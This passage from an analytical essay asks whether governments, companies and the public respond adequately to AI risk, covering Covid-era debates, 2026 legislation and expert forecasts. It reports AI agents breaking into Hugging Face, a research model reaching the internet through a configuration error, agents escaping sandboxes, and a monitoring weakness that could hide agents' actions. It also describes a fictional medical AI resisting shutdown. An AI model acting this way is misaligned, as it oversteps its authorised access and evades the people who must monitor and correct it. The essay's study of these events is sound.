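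He had some sympathy for the hope that advisers who understood the risks would be more senior by the next crisis. But he wrote that anyone who relies on governments to behave sensibly after a warning shot has to explain why the voices of reason will be so much more effective in 2041 than they were in 2021.

### Was it a fair test?

One objection is that many officials believed the virus came from animals, in which case Covid-19 was no particular reason to ban laboratory work. Rob Bensinger replied that governments had also neglected vaccine development, which protects against natural viruses too. He added that the step from a possible laboratory leak to a definite one is small compared with the step from an early AI accident to a superintelligent system with the wrong goals. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, expected people to explain away AI accidents too, for example by blaming them on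 one company's wicked chief executive.

Others asked how hard anyone had tried to change policy. Readers could not name much campaigning against gain-of-function research, and one who had advised the British government described the opposite experience to Soares's. He had published a paper on managing risks, found that almost nobody else was pressing for changes to risk management, and thought the work went much better than expected. He acknowledged that he may have been lucky, or that Britain may be easier to influence than the United States. His account is about a government's willingness to improve its planning, which requires much less sacrifice than giving up a profitable technology.

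The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo accepted that the pandemic was discouraging but called it only one example. He wrote that governments are large and erratic and can be competent at one task while failing at an easier one. He suggested there was perhaps a 10% hope of sane behaviour on AI. A simple case illustrates how much one failure should change a person's expectations. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that governments handle 10% of such warnings well and that they handle 50% well, so she expects a good response 30% of the time. After one failure, the 10% rate becomes 64% likely (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.5)), but her expectation for the next warning falls only from 30% to 24%. She should lower it further if she also thinks the next problem is much harder, but that further reduction isn't based on the pandemic.

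Critics cited other cases where governments acted strongly, including the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Y2K repairs, asteroid tracking, and the American programme that secured former Soviet weapons. These cases show that governments can mobilise, but not all of them show that governments direct their efforts well, since the reaction to 11 September also helped lead to the Iraq War.

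Bans are a closer comparison, and their record is mixed. One reader recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg's conclusion that things are easy to ban if nobody really wants them, as with chemical weapons, CFCs and human cloning. Another thought that slowing the spread of nuclear weapons was a bigger achievement than banning gain-of-function research would be, because many states wanted the bomb. But the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep it from others and could pressure their allies, whereas with AI the strongest countries would have to restrain themselves.

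Several AI safety researchers, including Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, objected that they had never hoped for much from governments. They expected a warning shot to change AI companies, by showing that the risk was real and moving more people into alignment work. The AI incidents of 2026 bear on that hope more directly than a pandemic can. Two readers put numbers on how much good a warning shot would do:

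| | Thomas Larsen | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| A warning shot happens | under 10% | 75% |
| People respond well | 80% | 17.5% (a good plan, 50%, and the influence to carry it out, 35%) |
| The response is enough | 70% | 5% |
| All of these | under 5.6% | about 0.7% |

Both called their estimates rough. Lifland also considered only futures that would end in catastrophe without a warning shot, which leaves out those where alignment is easy. Even so, they disagree most about whether a good response would be enough, and the pandemic offers little evidence on that.

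Bensinger's fullest answer, a reply to a critic who thought Soares knew too little about politics, rests mainly on the difficulty of the problem. He considers AI harder than anything governments have achieved, including their best work on nuclear weapons, Y2K and asteroids, and says the argument was never that governments always fail. Before relying on governments, he wants clear signs that outsiders can make at least one of them perform better than any government has before. Covid-19 was a rare chance to try, and in his view the effort didn't even bring governments up to their past best. He concludes that people should place less of their hope in governments, though not that they should give up.

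This reply answers the examples of past success only for someone who already agrees that AI is that hard. It also overlooks vaccine development, where governments did better than ever before. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. The previous record, for mumps, was about four years. Governments paid for much of the development and guaranteed sales in advance. They can apparently beat their own record when they can buy the solution and companies profit by supplying it. This is encouraging for funding alignment research, but much less so for stopping an AI race.

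### Gain-of-function research since 2022

The United States stopped funding some of this research in 2014, after an uproar over experiments with bird flu, and lifted the pause in 2017. A 2021 Senate bill to make a halt permanent stalled.

On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an order that went further than anything Soares had seen when he wrote. It directed agencies to end federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries with inadequate oversight, and to pause such funding at home until the government had a stricter policy. The National Institutes of Health suspended dozens of projects that summer. The new policy was due within 120 days, but the deadline passed in September 2025 without one. Because the pause lasts only until new rules replace it, the content of those rules matters more than the order. The order also restricted only federal funding,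 and called only for a strategy on privately funded work.

"Approximately nothing" therefore no longer describes American policy fairly. The change came five years after the pandemic began, under a new administration that had taken office convinced that the virus had leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan. That doesn't look like the gradual rise of better advisers that Soares had considered. Three months after the order, the same administration cancelled nearly $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, probably the most useful tool the pandemic had produced. These events fit Kokotajlo's erratic government better than one that always fails or reliably learns.

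Soares's test was about the whole world, though, and on that he has been closer to right. In May 2025 the WHO's members adopted a pandemic agreement, after a committee vote of 124 to none with 11 abstentions. The United States, which was leaving the organisation, took no part. The agreement covers prevention, the supply of vaccines and the sharing of research, but it does not ban gain-of-function work. Countries could not sign it until they had settled an annex on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines made from them, and they gave themselves another year to do that. The agreement takes effect only once sixty countries have ratified it.

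## How have governments, companies and the public responded to AI risk so far?

In November 2023 the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett argued that many stories of AI catastrophe wrongly assume that society will fail to see the danger until it is too late, or will see it and do little, unless a small group of AI safety researchers steps in. He called this the "assumption of an inattentive humanity". He thought there were already clear signs that it was false, and that society would give AI risk something close to the attention it deserves.

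Barnett's evidence came mostly from 2023. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety, and Britain had hosted an international summit on it. Leading AI scientists had signed a statement warning of human extinction, and signatories of an open letter had asked companies to pause training larger models. Congress had held a hearing and was discussing new laws. All this happened while AI was still fairly harmless and had barely affected the economy, so Barnett expected the rules to get stricter as systems became more capable.

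He thought that people plan ahead and often listen to well-informed experts. He also expected AI to improve visibly over years, which would give researchers time to study its failures. He worried less about indifference than about hasty, badly designed rules. His example was an American copyright law from 1998 that made it a crime to break digital locks, even where the copying was legal. Some critics say the law discouraged research on computer security.

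Barnett also gave a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt AI safety rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Such rules might require a company to test a model in a simulated world or have a second model judge whether the first is lying.

### Barnett's forecast after three years

The signs he relied on have had mixed fates.

| Barnett's evidence in 2023 | What happened next |
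|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | President Trump revoked it on his first day in office, in January 2025 |
| The British summit | More summits followed, but the United States and Britain did not sign the declaration at the 2025 summit in Paris |
| The letter asking for a pause | No leading company paused at the time |
| Talk of new federal laws | Congress had passed no law on the safety of the most capable systems by early December 2026 |
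| Wide press coverage | AI became a major issue in the 2026 midterm elections |

The executive order was the most concrete item on his list, because it required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. It lasted less than fifteen months. A later Trump order, number 14409, rejects "overly burdensome" regulation and rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The order does include measures on national security.

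California has come closest to what Barnett predicted. Its 2025 law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, requires large developers to report serious safety incidents, including cases where a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. But the law doesn't prescribe a specific test for deception, so a company that looks less carefully may find fewer incidents to report.

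Barnett's forecast has eight years left to run, and the lack of federal rules so far is only weak evidence against it. If the chance of such rules is the same each year and comes to 75% (the middle of his range) by the end of 2034, there is still a 69% chance of seeing none in the first three years. For a pessimist who put the total at 20%, that chance would be 94%. Someone who had thought Barnett and the pessimist equally likely to be right should now put the chance that Barnett is right at 42%, down from 50%.

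Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, agreed with him in early 2026, apparently expecting the government to act, but not soon. Mantic's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* lists their odds: 82% for American rules on uncovering AI deception before 2035, 83% for rules on reporting AI incidents by 2028, but only 23% for any federal AI safety law or executive order during 2026.

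### Would people forget a serious incident?

Barnett's post also revived an older disagreement that comes close to a direct test. *The next decades might be wild* (2022), by the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, tells a story in which somebody in the 2030s uses a stolen AI system to make a germ that kills about a thousand people. No major law follows, and the public forgets the incident after a week. Later a medical AI hacks a large cluster of computer chips and resists attempts to turn it off, until people have to destroy the whole facility. Incidents of this size become common. The public is concerned, but forgets each one as quickly as "an oil spill in the 2010s or a crypto scam in 2022".

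Schubert replied that people would be much more alarmed than they are in Hobbhahn's story. An oil spill is a familiar kind of accident, and people don't expect one spill to lead to many more. The harm in the story comes from a new and poorly understood technology that gets much more powerful every year, so each incident would make people worry about the next.

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. The break-in happened during a test of the agents' hacking skills. It was rather like the medical AI's break-in, but did far less harm than the incidents in Hobbhahn's story.

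Attention to the breach lasted for months. Two months after it, senators from both parties were preparing an AI safety bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*. Within days, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill, a bipartisan push that Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, attributed to panic. In November, more than two dozen members of the House of Representatives formed a caucus whose work will include investigating AI failures quickly and advising Congress on them. Nearly five months after the breach, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) still cited unauthorised cyberattacks by AI systems as a reason lawmakers felt they had to act.

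Schubert's prediction about attention was clearly better than Hobbhahn's. The real incident was milder than the invented ones, so by Hobbhahn's reasoning people should have forgotten it even sooner, which makes the result more striking.

It is only one incident, though, and the first of its kind to become widely known. The public Hobbhahn describes had grown used to such incidents after seeing many of them, and that could still happen. OpenAI's later disclosures also kept the subject in the news. By late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

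Other parts of Hobbhahn's story have held up better and are fairly close to the American record so far. He imagined the public strongly demanding regulation, as it did for banks after 2008, and governments responding with laws that "basically achieve nothing". He also imagined officials too busy with scams and lawsuits to pass any foundational law. He said he had low confidence in the details, and in April 2023 he added that he had come to expect many of the events he had placed in the 2030s to happen before 2030.

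### What did the public notice?

In a September 2026 poll by AP and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans said AI had been developing "too fast". In an NBC exit poll that November, 23% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor. CBS News exit polls, reported in *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), found that big majorities opposed building data centres in their own communities.

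US voters sided against the AI industry on all but one of 41 local measures to restrict data centres in ten states, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. In the midterms, Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from the Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). One network of pro-AI campaign groups had reported raising more than $75 million by the spring, but such groups struggled to turn their spending into victories, as Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*.

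It is much less clear how many of these voters had a catastrophe in mind. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that voters' main concerns were the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy. It describes data centres as one of the few visible parts of AI, and so a natural target for worries about jobs and electricity bills. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a 2025 poll in which every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI. In March 2026, a protest against the AI race outside the offices of Anthropic, which makes Claude, drew at most a couple of hundred people.

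Yudkowsky predicted in his fire alarm essay that any public panic would focus on lesser dangers, and so far this looks about right. A limit on data centres in one Ohio county protects its residents from higher bills, but the developer may build in another state instead. In Washington, the bill that moved fastest after the election was also about data centres, specifically their energy use and permits. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance it, while the bills on the safety of frontier models were still pending.

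Campaigners disagree about whether this matters. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that people who talk about the harms they feel now may still believe in the larger ones. He thinks efforts to address extinction risk will fail in Congress without allies who care about jobs, children and surveillance. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a movement covering every complaint about AI would eventually drop existential risk, because popular causes don't always make good policy. Anger about data centres is a step towards an adequate response if McCoy is right, but if Leicht is right it uses up the attention that such a response needs.

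### What did the companies do?

In February 2026, months before the breach, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. James Miller imagined the same race between countries rather than companies.

After the breach, companies showed some restraint. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training. In September one of its research models exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company again stopped training its most capable models. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also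 shelved the planned October release of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

OpenAI seems to have used the September pause well. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they escaped to the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. The company says it fixed these flaws and found no route that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors. The outside evidence is less complete. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

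These pauses count only a little against the inadequacy view. OpenAI acted after a public scandal, when further break-ins could have lost it customers and brought lawsuits, so it already had an incentive to be cautious. Its pause also lasted only eleven days. Shelving a finished model probably cost more, so it is better evidence against the view.

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate on how fast it moves, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. This is the only part of the plan that a company can adopt without waiting for its rivals, whose agreement is needed to coordinate the pace and so end the race.

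Anthropic also drafted a bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that it would make the largest developers test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and report major incidents. Registered outside evaluators would have to tell the Department of Commerce within 72 hours of finding certain kinds of imminent risk. One would expect a company that wants to get out of a bad equilibrium to ask for rules that bind its competitors as well as itself. But the draft would also override some state laws, which would benefit any large developer.

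### What did governments do?

In late September, Trump signed an accord on AI at the White House with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI runs on. The accord calls for internal and external auditors to assess safety, but it is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. The same month, after a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a wider dialogue on the most advanced systems, Axios reported.

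Promises like these are weak evidence for either view, though the dialogue might be useful later. Two governments that wanted to limit AI development after a serious incident could agree on a limit faster if their officials already knew each other.

Congress has many proposals but no clear consensus. The strictest, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would bar companies from training advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules. It would also completely ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people across most fields. Individuals who recklessly broke some of its provisions could face up to twenty years in prison.

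The FRONTIER Act is more moderate and has sponsors in both parties. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in June 2026, before the breach, but the breach may help to explain how the bill has changed since. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that early in June, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By November Trahan was working on a stricter version of the FRONTIER Act that would override only weaker state laws, expand incident reporting, and require audits where AI systems help to build new ones with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. The Democrats had also just won both houses of Congress, so the election may explain the stricter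 text just as well as the breach does.

Some obstacles are of the kind Yudkowsky describes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take business away from their own committees. These leaders may still care about AI risk, but each has something to lose from the arrangement that might deal with it best.

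The states have moved faster. California and New York have both passed laws regulating frontier developers, and New York's, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that wants mandatory audits of frontier developers, told AP that state laws like these add to the pressure on Congress, and that she was more hopeful about federal rules than a year earlier.

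The European Union passed a broad AI law in 2024, well before any incident like the one in July, which supports Barnett's view. In July 2026 it postponed the law's duties for "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. These duties aren't mainly about losing control of AI. The law has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, and lawyers are still working out what they require. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that companies must report serious incidents, based partly on the purpose of the rules as well as their wording. The official guidelines cover serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or the hardware it runs on. A company might dispute whether that includes an attack by its model on somebody else.

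Some governments are also trying to understand AI systems better. According to LawAI, Germany is setting up an institute, inspired by Britain's AI Security Institute, to evaluate frontier models. Such an institute helps a government notice danger, but its findings will reduce the risk only if someone has the power to act on them.

### Would the proposed powers be enough?

Two of the American proposals would let the government stop a dangerous model, but the FRONTIER Act would make this much easier than Anthropic's draft would. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, release or internal use if it posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". Under Anthropic's draft, the Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. It would need to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological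 weapon, a cyberattack, or the model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

Baker Botts notes that, judging by the companies' own reports, no AI incident has yet done damage on that scale. The test in the draft is what might happen rather than what has happened, so a government could in principle use the power after a milder incident like the one in July. But it would still have to persuade a judge that something far worse was coming soon, and few warning shots would be enough to show that.

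A higher bar has the advantage of making it harder for a government to shut down a company for political reasons or in a panic over a harmless fault. Barnett worried about that sort of mistake. Which proposal is better depends partly on how much warning a dangerous system would give. Neither would help if officials learned of the danger only after the damage was done.

### How fast is a law compared with AI?

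METR estimates how capable AI systems are by the length of the tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Between 2019 and 2025, this length doubled about every seven months. More recent estimates, including one by Britain's AI Security Institute, put the doubling time at about four months.

If the length of task that AI systems can manage keeps doubling every four months, it will double six times while a law takes two years to pass and come into force, growing by a factor of 64. Systems that could manage a one-hour task when a senator introduced the bill would manage a 64-hour task, or eight working days, by the time the law applied. With the older seven-month doubling time, the factor is about 11. The European Union has delayed some of its high-risk duties by sixteen months, which at the four-month pace is four doublings, or a factor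 of 16.

A task 64 times as long isn't 64 times as dangerous, and nobody knows whether the trend will last. The calculation also assumes that the law describes today's systems and never changes. But the bill from Sanders and Casar defines an advanced system by the computing power used to train it, and lets the head of the new department adjust that threshold every year. An emergency power like the one in the FRONTIER Act could work within days once granted, however long Congress had taken to grant it. Legislative delay therefore matters most before Congress passes the first good law.

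Only a little more than one doubling time had passed between the breach and early December, so it is too soon to call Congress's response a failure. Companies can respond much faster. OpenAI's eleven-day pause lasted about a tenth of a doubling time. At that rate of progress, the pause would leave the company about 6% behind where it would otherwise have been, which may explain both why a company can accept such a pause and why the pause changes so little.

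Another solution is to slow down the technology instead of speeding up the law. In early December a group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the 1980s campaign for a nuclear freeze. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, says that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. But Congress, or another body with similar powers, would have to impose the pause first.

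### AI and the five conditions for sleepwalking

AI seems to meet the first of Schubert's five conditions that make sleepwalking more likely, which is speed, because a system could become dangerous over a few months while legislation usually takes years. So far, though, the danger has built up in public, unlike in the scenario where a small team develops AI in a basement.

AI risk is only partly observable. Outsiders can see that AI is becoming more capable much more easily than they can see whether it is becoming less safe. The July breach became public within days, but many of the affected organisations learned of unauthorised activity only after OpenAI searched its own records. METR and Redwood's finding about hidden actions suggests that even a developer can miss some of what its agents do. Purser also says it is getting harder to understand why the models do what they do.

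Of the conditions Schubert listed in 2016, salience has changed the most. Hardly any politician talked about AI risk then, and a decade later a majority of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. But losing control of AI may still be much less salient than the price of electricity.

Conflict is severe. Companies compete with each other, Trump sees AI as vital to competition with other countries, and Anthropic weakened its pledge because of what its rivals might do. Even the law that Congress seemed most likely to pass in December 2026 was about rivalry, since it would restrict sales of advanced chips to China. A scandal over Nvidia's links with China had sped it up more than any fear of rogue AI had. Such limits might slow Chinese developers, but they wouldn't require American ones to be more careful.

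People disagree about whether alignment is harder than first thought, and none of these laws or polls can settle the question. So AI meets two of the conditions fairly clearly and two in part. It looks more like the fast, contested danger in the earlier table of invented forecasts, where forecasters were too optimistic, than the slow, visible one, where they were too gloomy.

### What would each view have predicted?

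Hobbhahn, Schubert and Barnett wrote down their expectations before the events. Most predictions in the table below are instead reconstructed from what each view implies, and anyone who writes predictions after the events can make either view look good.

| What happened | Sleepwalk bias | Civilizational inadequacy | Which does it favour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People still discussed the July breach months later | Expected | Unexpected on Hobbhahn's version, allowed by Yudkowsky's | Schubert over Hobbhahn, but not over Yudkowsky |
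| Public anger centred on data centres | Strong reaction expected, target unspecified | Panic about lesser dangers | Inadequacy, slightly |
| Anthropic weakened its pause pledge | Not expected | Expected in a race | Inadequacy |
| OpenAI paused training for days or weeks | Expected | Expected, if cheap | Cannot tell |
| OpenAI shelved a new model | Expected | Somewhat surprising | Sleepwalk bias, slightly |
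| California and New York regulated frontier AI | Expected | Expected only if the laws are weak | Cannot tell until someone enforces them |
| The White House accord and the dialogue with China | Expected as a first step | Expected as a substitute for action | Cannot tell |
| No federal law five months after the breach | Expected to come later | Expected | Cannot tell yet |

Government promises help least in deciding between the two views, since one side can call a promise the beginning of a response and the other can call it a way of avoiding one. The views differ most over what happens when safety requires large sacrifices. There is little evidence on this because the events of 2026 have so far required few such sacrifices.

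The last row could change quickly. Aroneanu told AP that once opposition to regulation broke, it would "break dramatically", which is how Jones and Baumgartner describe governments that ignore a problem and then change policy abruptly. The Democrats who take over Congress in January 2027 campaigned partly on AI, but Trump can veto what they pass. If they do get a law through, that would mostly confirm what the reaction to the breach already suggests, that people don't ignore AI incidents. A law that also made companies delay profitable models, and that the government enforced against a company that objected, would be stronger evidence against the inadequacy view.

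## Does the case for near-certain catastrophe depend on society failing to act?

Governments and companies have responded to AI risk more than some pessimists expected, but if the problem is hard enough, even a strong response may not change the outcome much. Rob Bensinger, Stefan Schubert and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who funds work on AI safety, debated this in April 2023. Bensinger had posted ten reasons why he expected AI to end in ruin. Nine were about AI itself, for example that nobody can inspect a modern system to check its goals. The other was that neither AI researchers nor the wider world was taking the danger seriously.

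Schubert called this nine-to-one split "symptomatic". He thought the list worked better as a set of reasons to take the risk seriously than as a prediction of ruin. Moskovitz had nearly the opposite complaint, that MIRI's argument seemed "almost more about sociology than computer science/security" because it assumed that people would react too late, refuse to give up rewards and fail to coordinate. He thought this was a big part of why the argument struck people as overconfident, since few believe that anyone can predict society that well.

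Bensinger (2023), in *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment*, argued that the case for near-certain catastrophe needs strong claims about how hard and strange two problems are, but only weak claims about society. One problem is alignment. The other, which he calls the deployment problem, is that once one group can build dangerous AI, others soon can too, and somebody has to prevent all of them from using it disastrously.

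A claim is weak in this sense if it rules out very little. "The council will never build anything" is a strong claim, while "the council won't build the best flood defences in history" is a weak one.

### Why Bensinger thinks weak claims are enough

Bensinger begins by pointing out that a response can be inadequate only relative to what the problem requires. If alignment is easy, it doesn't matter that few people work on it. If slowing down is unnecessary, people can answer "So? Why should they?" to the complaint that governments haven't limited the size of AI training runs. This is why he discusses AI before society.

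He then argues that a good outcome requires people to solve both problems, and that each involves getting many things right, some of them unlike anything governments or companies have done before. He would need a strong theory of why civilization will behave so unusually to expect success, whereas expecting failure only requires him to predict that it won't. His one firm assumption is that humanity doesn't reliably increase its efforts to match the size and difficulty of a problem. If it did, he adds, people would have started work on AI risk early and left plenty of margin.

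His view therefore allows for a strong public reaction, and he says he is quite unsure whether people will panic and ban a lot of AI. But a panic might delay superintelligence by five years, or by twenty with amazing luck, and he would still expect a catastrophe if superintelligence came in 2055 instead of 2035.

The weak point is the step from "many things must go right" to "they probably won't". Suppose a good outcome needs ten successes, each with an 80% chance. If they are independent, all ten happen about 11% of the time. But a serious effort would improve the chances of all ten together. Suppose the world is equally likely to take the problem seriously or not, and each success has a 98% chance if it does and a 62% chance if it doesn't. Each success still has an 80% chance on average, but all ten now happen about 41% of the time. Bensinger himself notes that NASA usually launches rockets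 successfully even though many parts have to work at once. A forecaster therefore has to judge how competent the whole effort would be, as well as count the requirements.

Whether people must solve both the governance problem and the technical one is also debatable. In a separate discussion, one commenter argued that governments competent enough to manage AI worldwide could agree not to build AGI for as long as they liked, so either good governance or a technical solution would mostly be enough. Bensinger would presumably reply that bans eventually end, but that is also a claim about society, because it depends on how long governments can keep an agreement.

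Moskovitz objected that the deployment problem is itself part of the societal response, because it includes races between companies, regulation, safety testing and decisions about publishing models. Bensinger partly agreed. He relies on the social claim that if fifty random large AI companies could use dangerous AGI, at least one would. This is a modest assumption only if many companies can get the technology, which depends partly on laws and security. If each company independently had a 5% chance of using it, the chance that at least one did would be 92% with fifty companies and 23% with five.

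Bensinger also accepted that forecasters' opinions about particular people matter. In his example, two forecasters who disagree about how readily Mark Zuckerberg would put the world at risk might also disagree about whether a careful AI project has eight months or twelve to make the world safe, a difference of only four months.

### What Yudkowsky told Ngo about governments

To show that Yudkowsky doesn't rely on a detailed theory of politics either, Bensinger quoted a 2021 conversation between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was more hopeful about governments. Ngo asked how governments would respond to AI. Yudkowsky asked why anyone would expect him to know, and said only that he was sceptical about "political things that go better than any political thing has ever gone before".

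When Ngo pressed him for predictions, he said his simplest guess was that governments wouldn't react, and would prepare for AGI about as well as they had prepared for the mortgage crisis of 2007. He wasn't sure that this was more than 50% likely, but he thought it much likelier than any similarly simple prediction. His upper limit for cooperation was what the United States and the Soviet Union did to avoid nuclear war, including setting up a direct line between their leaders, and he doubted that governments today could manage even that.

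Roughly even odds that governments do nothing aren't enough on their own to make catastrophe nearly certain. Yudkowsky's pessimism comes largely from the difficulty of the problem. In another answer, he said that people would be "VASTLY safer" in a world where only two actors could ever build AGI, but that their chance of survival would still not be over 50%. Two actors could negotiate far more easily than dozens, so his pessimism even in that case supports Bensinger's account of the argument.

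One of Yudkowsky's remarks supports Moskovitz instead, because it bases some of his pessimism on society's apparent lack of preparation. Yudkowsky had said that the last hope was a "miracle", meaning some unexpected good fortune. Ngo asked whether the chance that one would save humanity was more or less than 10%. Yudkowsky said less, but added that much of the reason was that people seemed too unprepared to take advantage of a miracle, not that one was so unlikely.

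They also disagreed about Covid-19, which was still spreading. Ngo suggested one possible lesson, that governments will restrict new technologies at colossal expense to avoid even a small risk of great harm. Yudkowsky called this absurdly optimistic. He pointed out that American regulators had stopped hospitals from using their own virus tests when the country badly needed more testing. Ngo replied that Yudkowsky was picking the pessimistic interpretation, and asked what could have led anyone to forecast the lockdowns.

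Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't forecast the Covid lockdowns. He had expected the virus to "rip through everything", and hadn't realised that lockdowns were an option. This is a clear case of sleepwalk bias in the best-known advocate of the inadequacy view. It also shows a limit of predicting "not that", because a rule against expecting governments to do what they have never done before would have ruled out the lockdowns. But the lockdowns didn't end the pandemic, and Yudkowsky could fairly reply that an unprecedented response may still not be enough.

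### How much effort would buy time?

Ngo tried to make the disagreement more concrete in a document that he and Yudkowsky discussed that autumn. He asked how much "competent power" governments would have to apply, and ranked past efforts for comparison. From lowest to highest, they were the bans on chemical and biological weapons, the response to Covid-19, nuclear non-proliferation, the International Space Station, the response to climate change, the Apollo programme and the two world wars. Apollo cost $156 billion in 2019 dollars and employed 400,000 people at its peak.

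Yudkowsky wrote that an effort on the scale of the Second World War "starts to buy significant amounts of time", but that nobody would reach or even approach that level before the world ended.

Ngo guessed that the United States and China could prevent any other country from leading in AI with about as much effort as it took to ban chemical weapons. Yudkowsky thought the effort would be closer to that of the First World War. People hated chemical weapons, and few businesses made money from the equipment needed to produce them. But AI chips are profitable for many American allies, and he thought the United States might have to threaten those allies with force.

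Carl Shulman agreed that AI would be much harder to ban than chemical weapons, but pointed out that the most advanced chips all come from a single supply chain, which relies on one Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print the finest circuits. This partly persuaded Yudkowsky, who said that cooperation on the scale of the First World War might be enough to control AI chips. He still worried that other countries would copy the supply chain. Shulman thought that if ASML vanished, the whole world working together would take between two and ten years to replace it.

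Ngo expected governments and the public to put as much competent effort into AI risk as they had put into fighting Covid-19, and thought it possible, though unlikely, that they would match the effort against climate change. He also gave a version of Schubert's explanation for failed prophecies, that problems become easier to understand and solve as they get closer. Yet he raised his estimate of AI risk without concluding that governments would sleepwalk. His reason was that the measures he had listed needed too much effort to justify his earlier optimism.

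Few people would expect governments to make a wartime-scale effort before a disaster, so Yudkowsky's prediction that they won't is not very controversial. His claim that anything much smaller would fail is controversial, and whether it is true depends mostly on facts about AI and computer chips.

### Does an uncertain response make catastrophe uncertain?

Schubert saw a tension between being unsure how society will respond and being nearly sure of catastrophe. Many people, he wrote, would argue that whether AI causes a catastrophe depends on the societal response, and that because this response is uncertain, the probability of catastrophe can't be very high. He added that the strength of this argument depends on how uncertain the response is.

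The argument works only if the risk varies a lot between responses that have a reasonable chance of happening. If a weak response left a 95% risk and a strong one left 85%, a forecaster's overall estimate would be at least 85%, however unsure she was about which response was coming. If only a wartime effort would help and she gave it a 1% chance, it could lower her estimate by at most one percentage point, even if it would remove the risk entirely.

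Bensinger partly accepted Schubert's argument. He wrote that uncertainty about how society will respond was "one of the largest reasons I still have any hope for the future". He thought uncertainty about how hard alignment is might be an even larger reason, because people have a great deal of evidence about how nations behave, whereas no number of failed attempts at alignment can rule out a brilliant technical idea tomorrow. But he considered it unlikely that either society's response or a technical breakthrough would prevent catastrophe, mainly because so much would have to go right.

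Yudkowsky also warns against using uncertainty as a reason for hope. He points out that a lottery ticket doesn't have a 50% chance of winning just because it will either win or lose. But everyone knows how few lottery tickets win, while people disagree about how many of the possible futures with AI turn out well, so the comparison can't settle that dispute.

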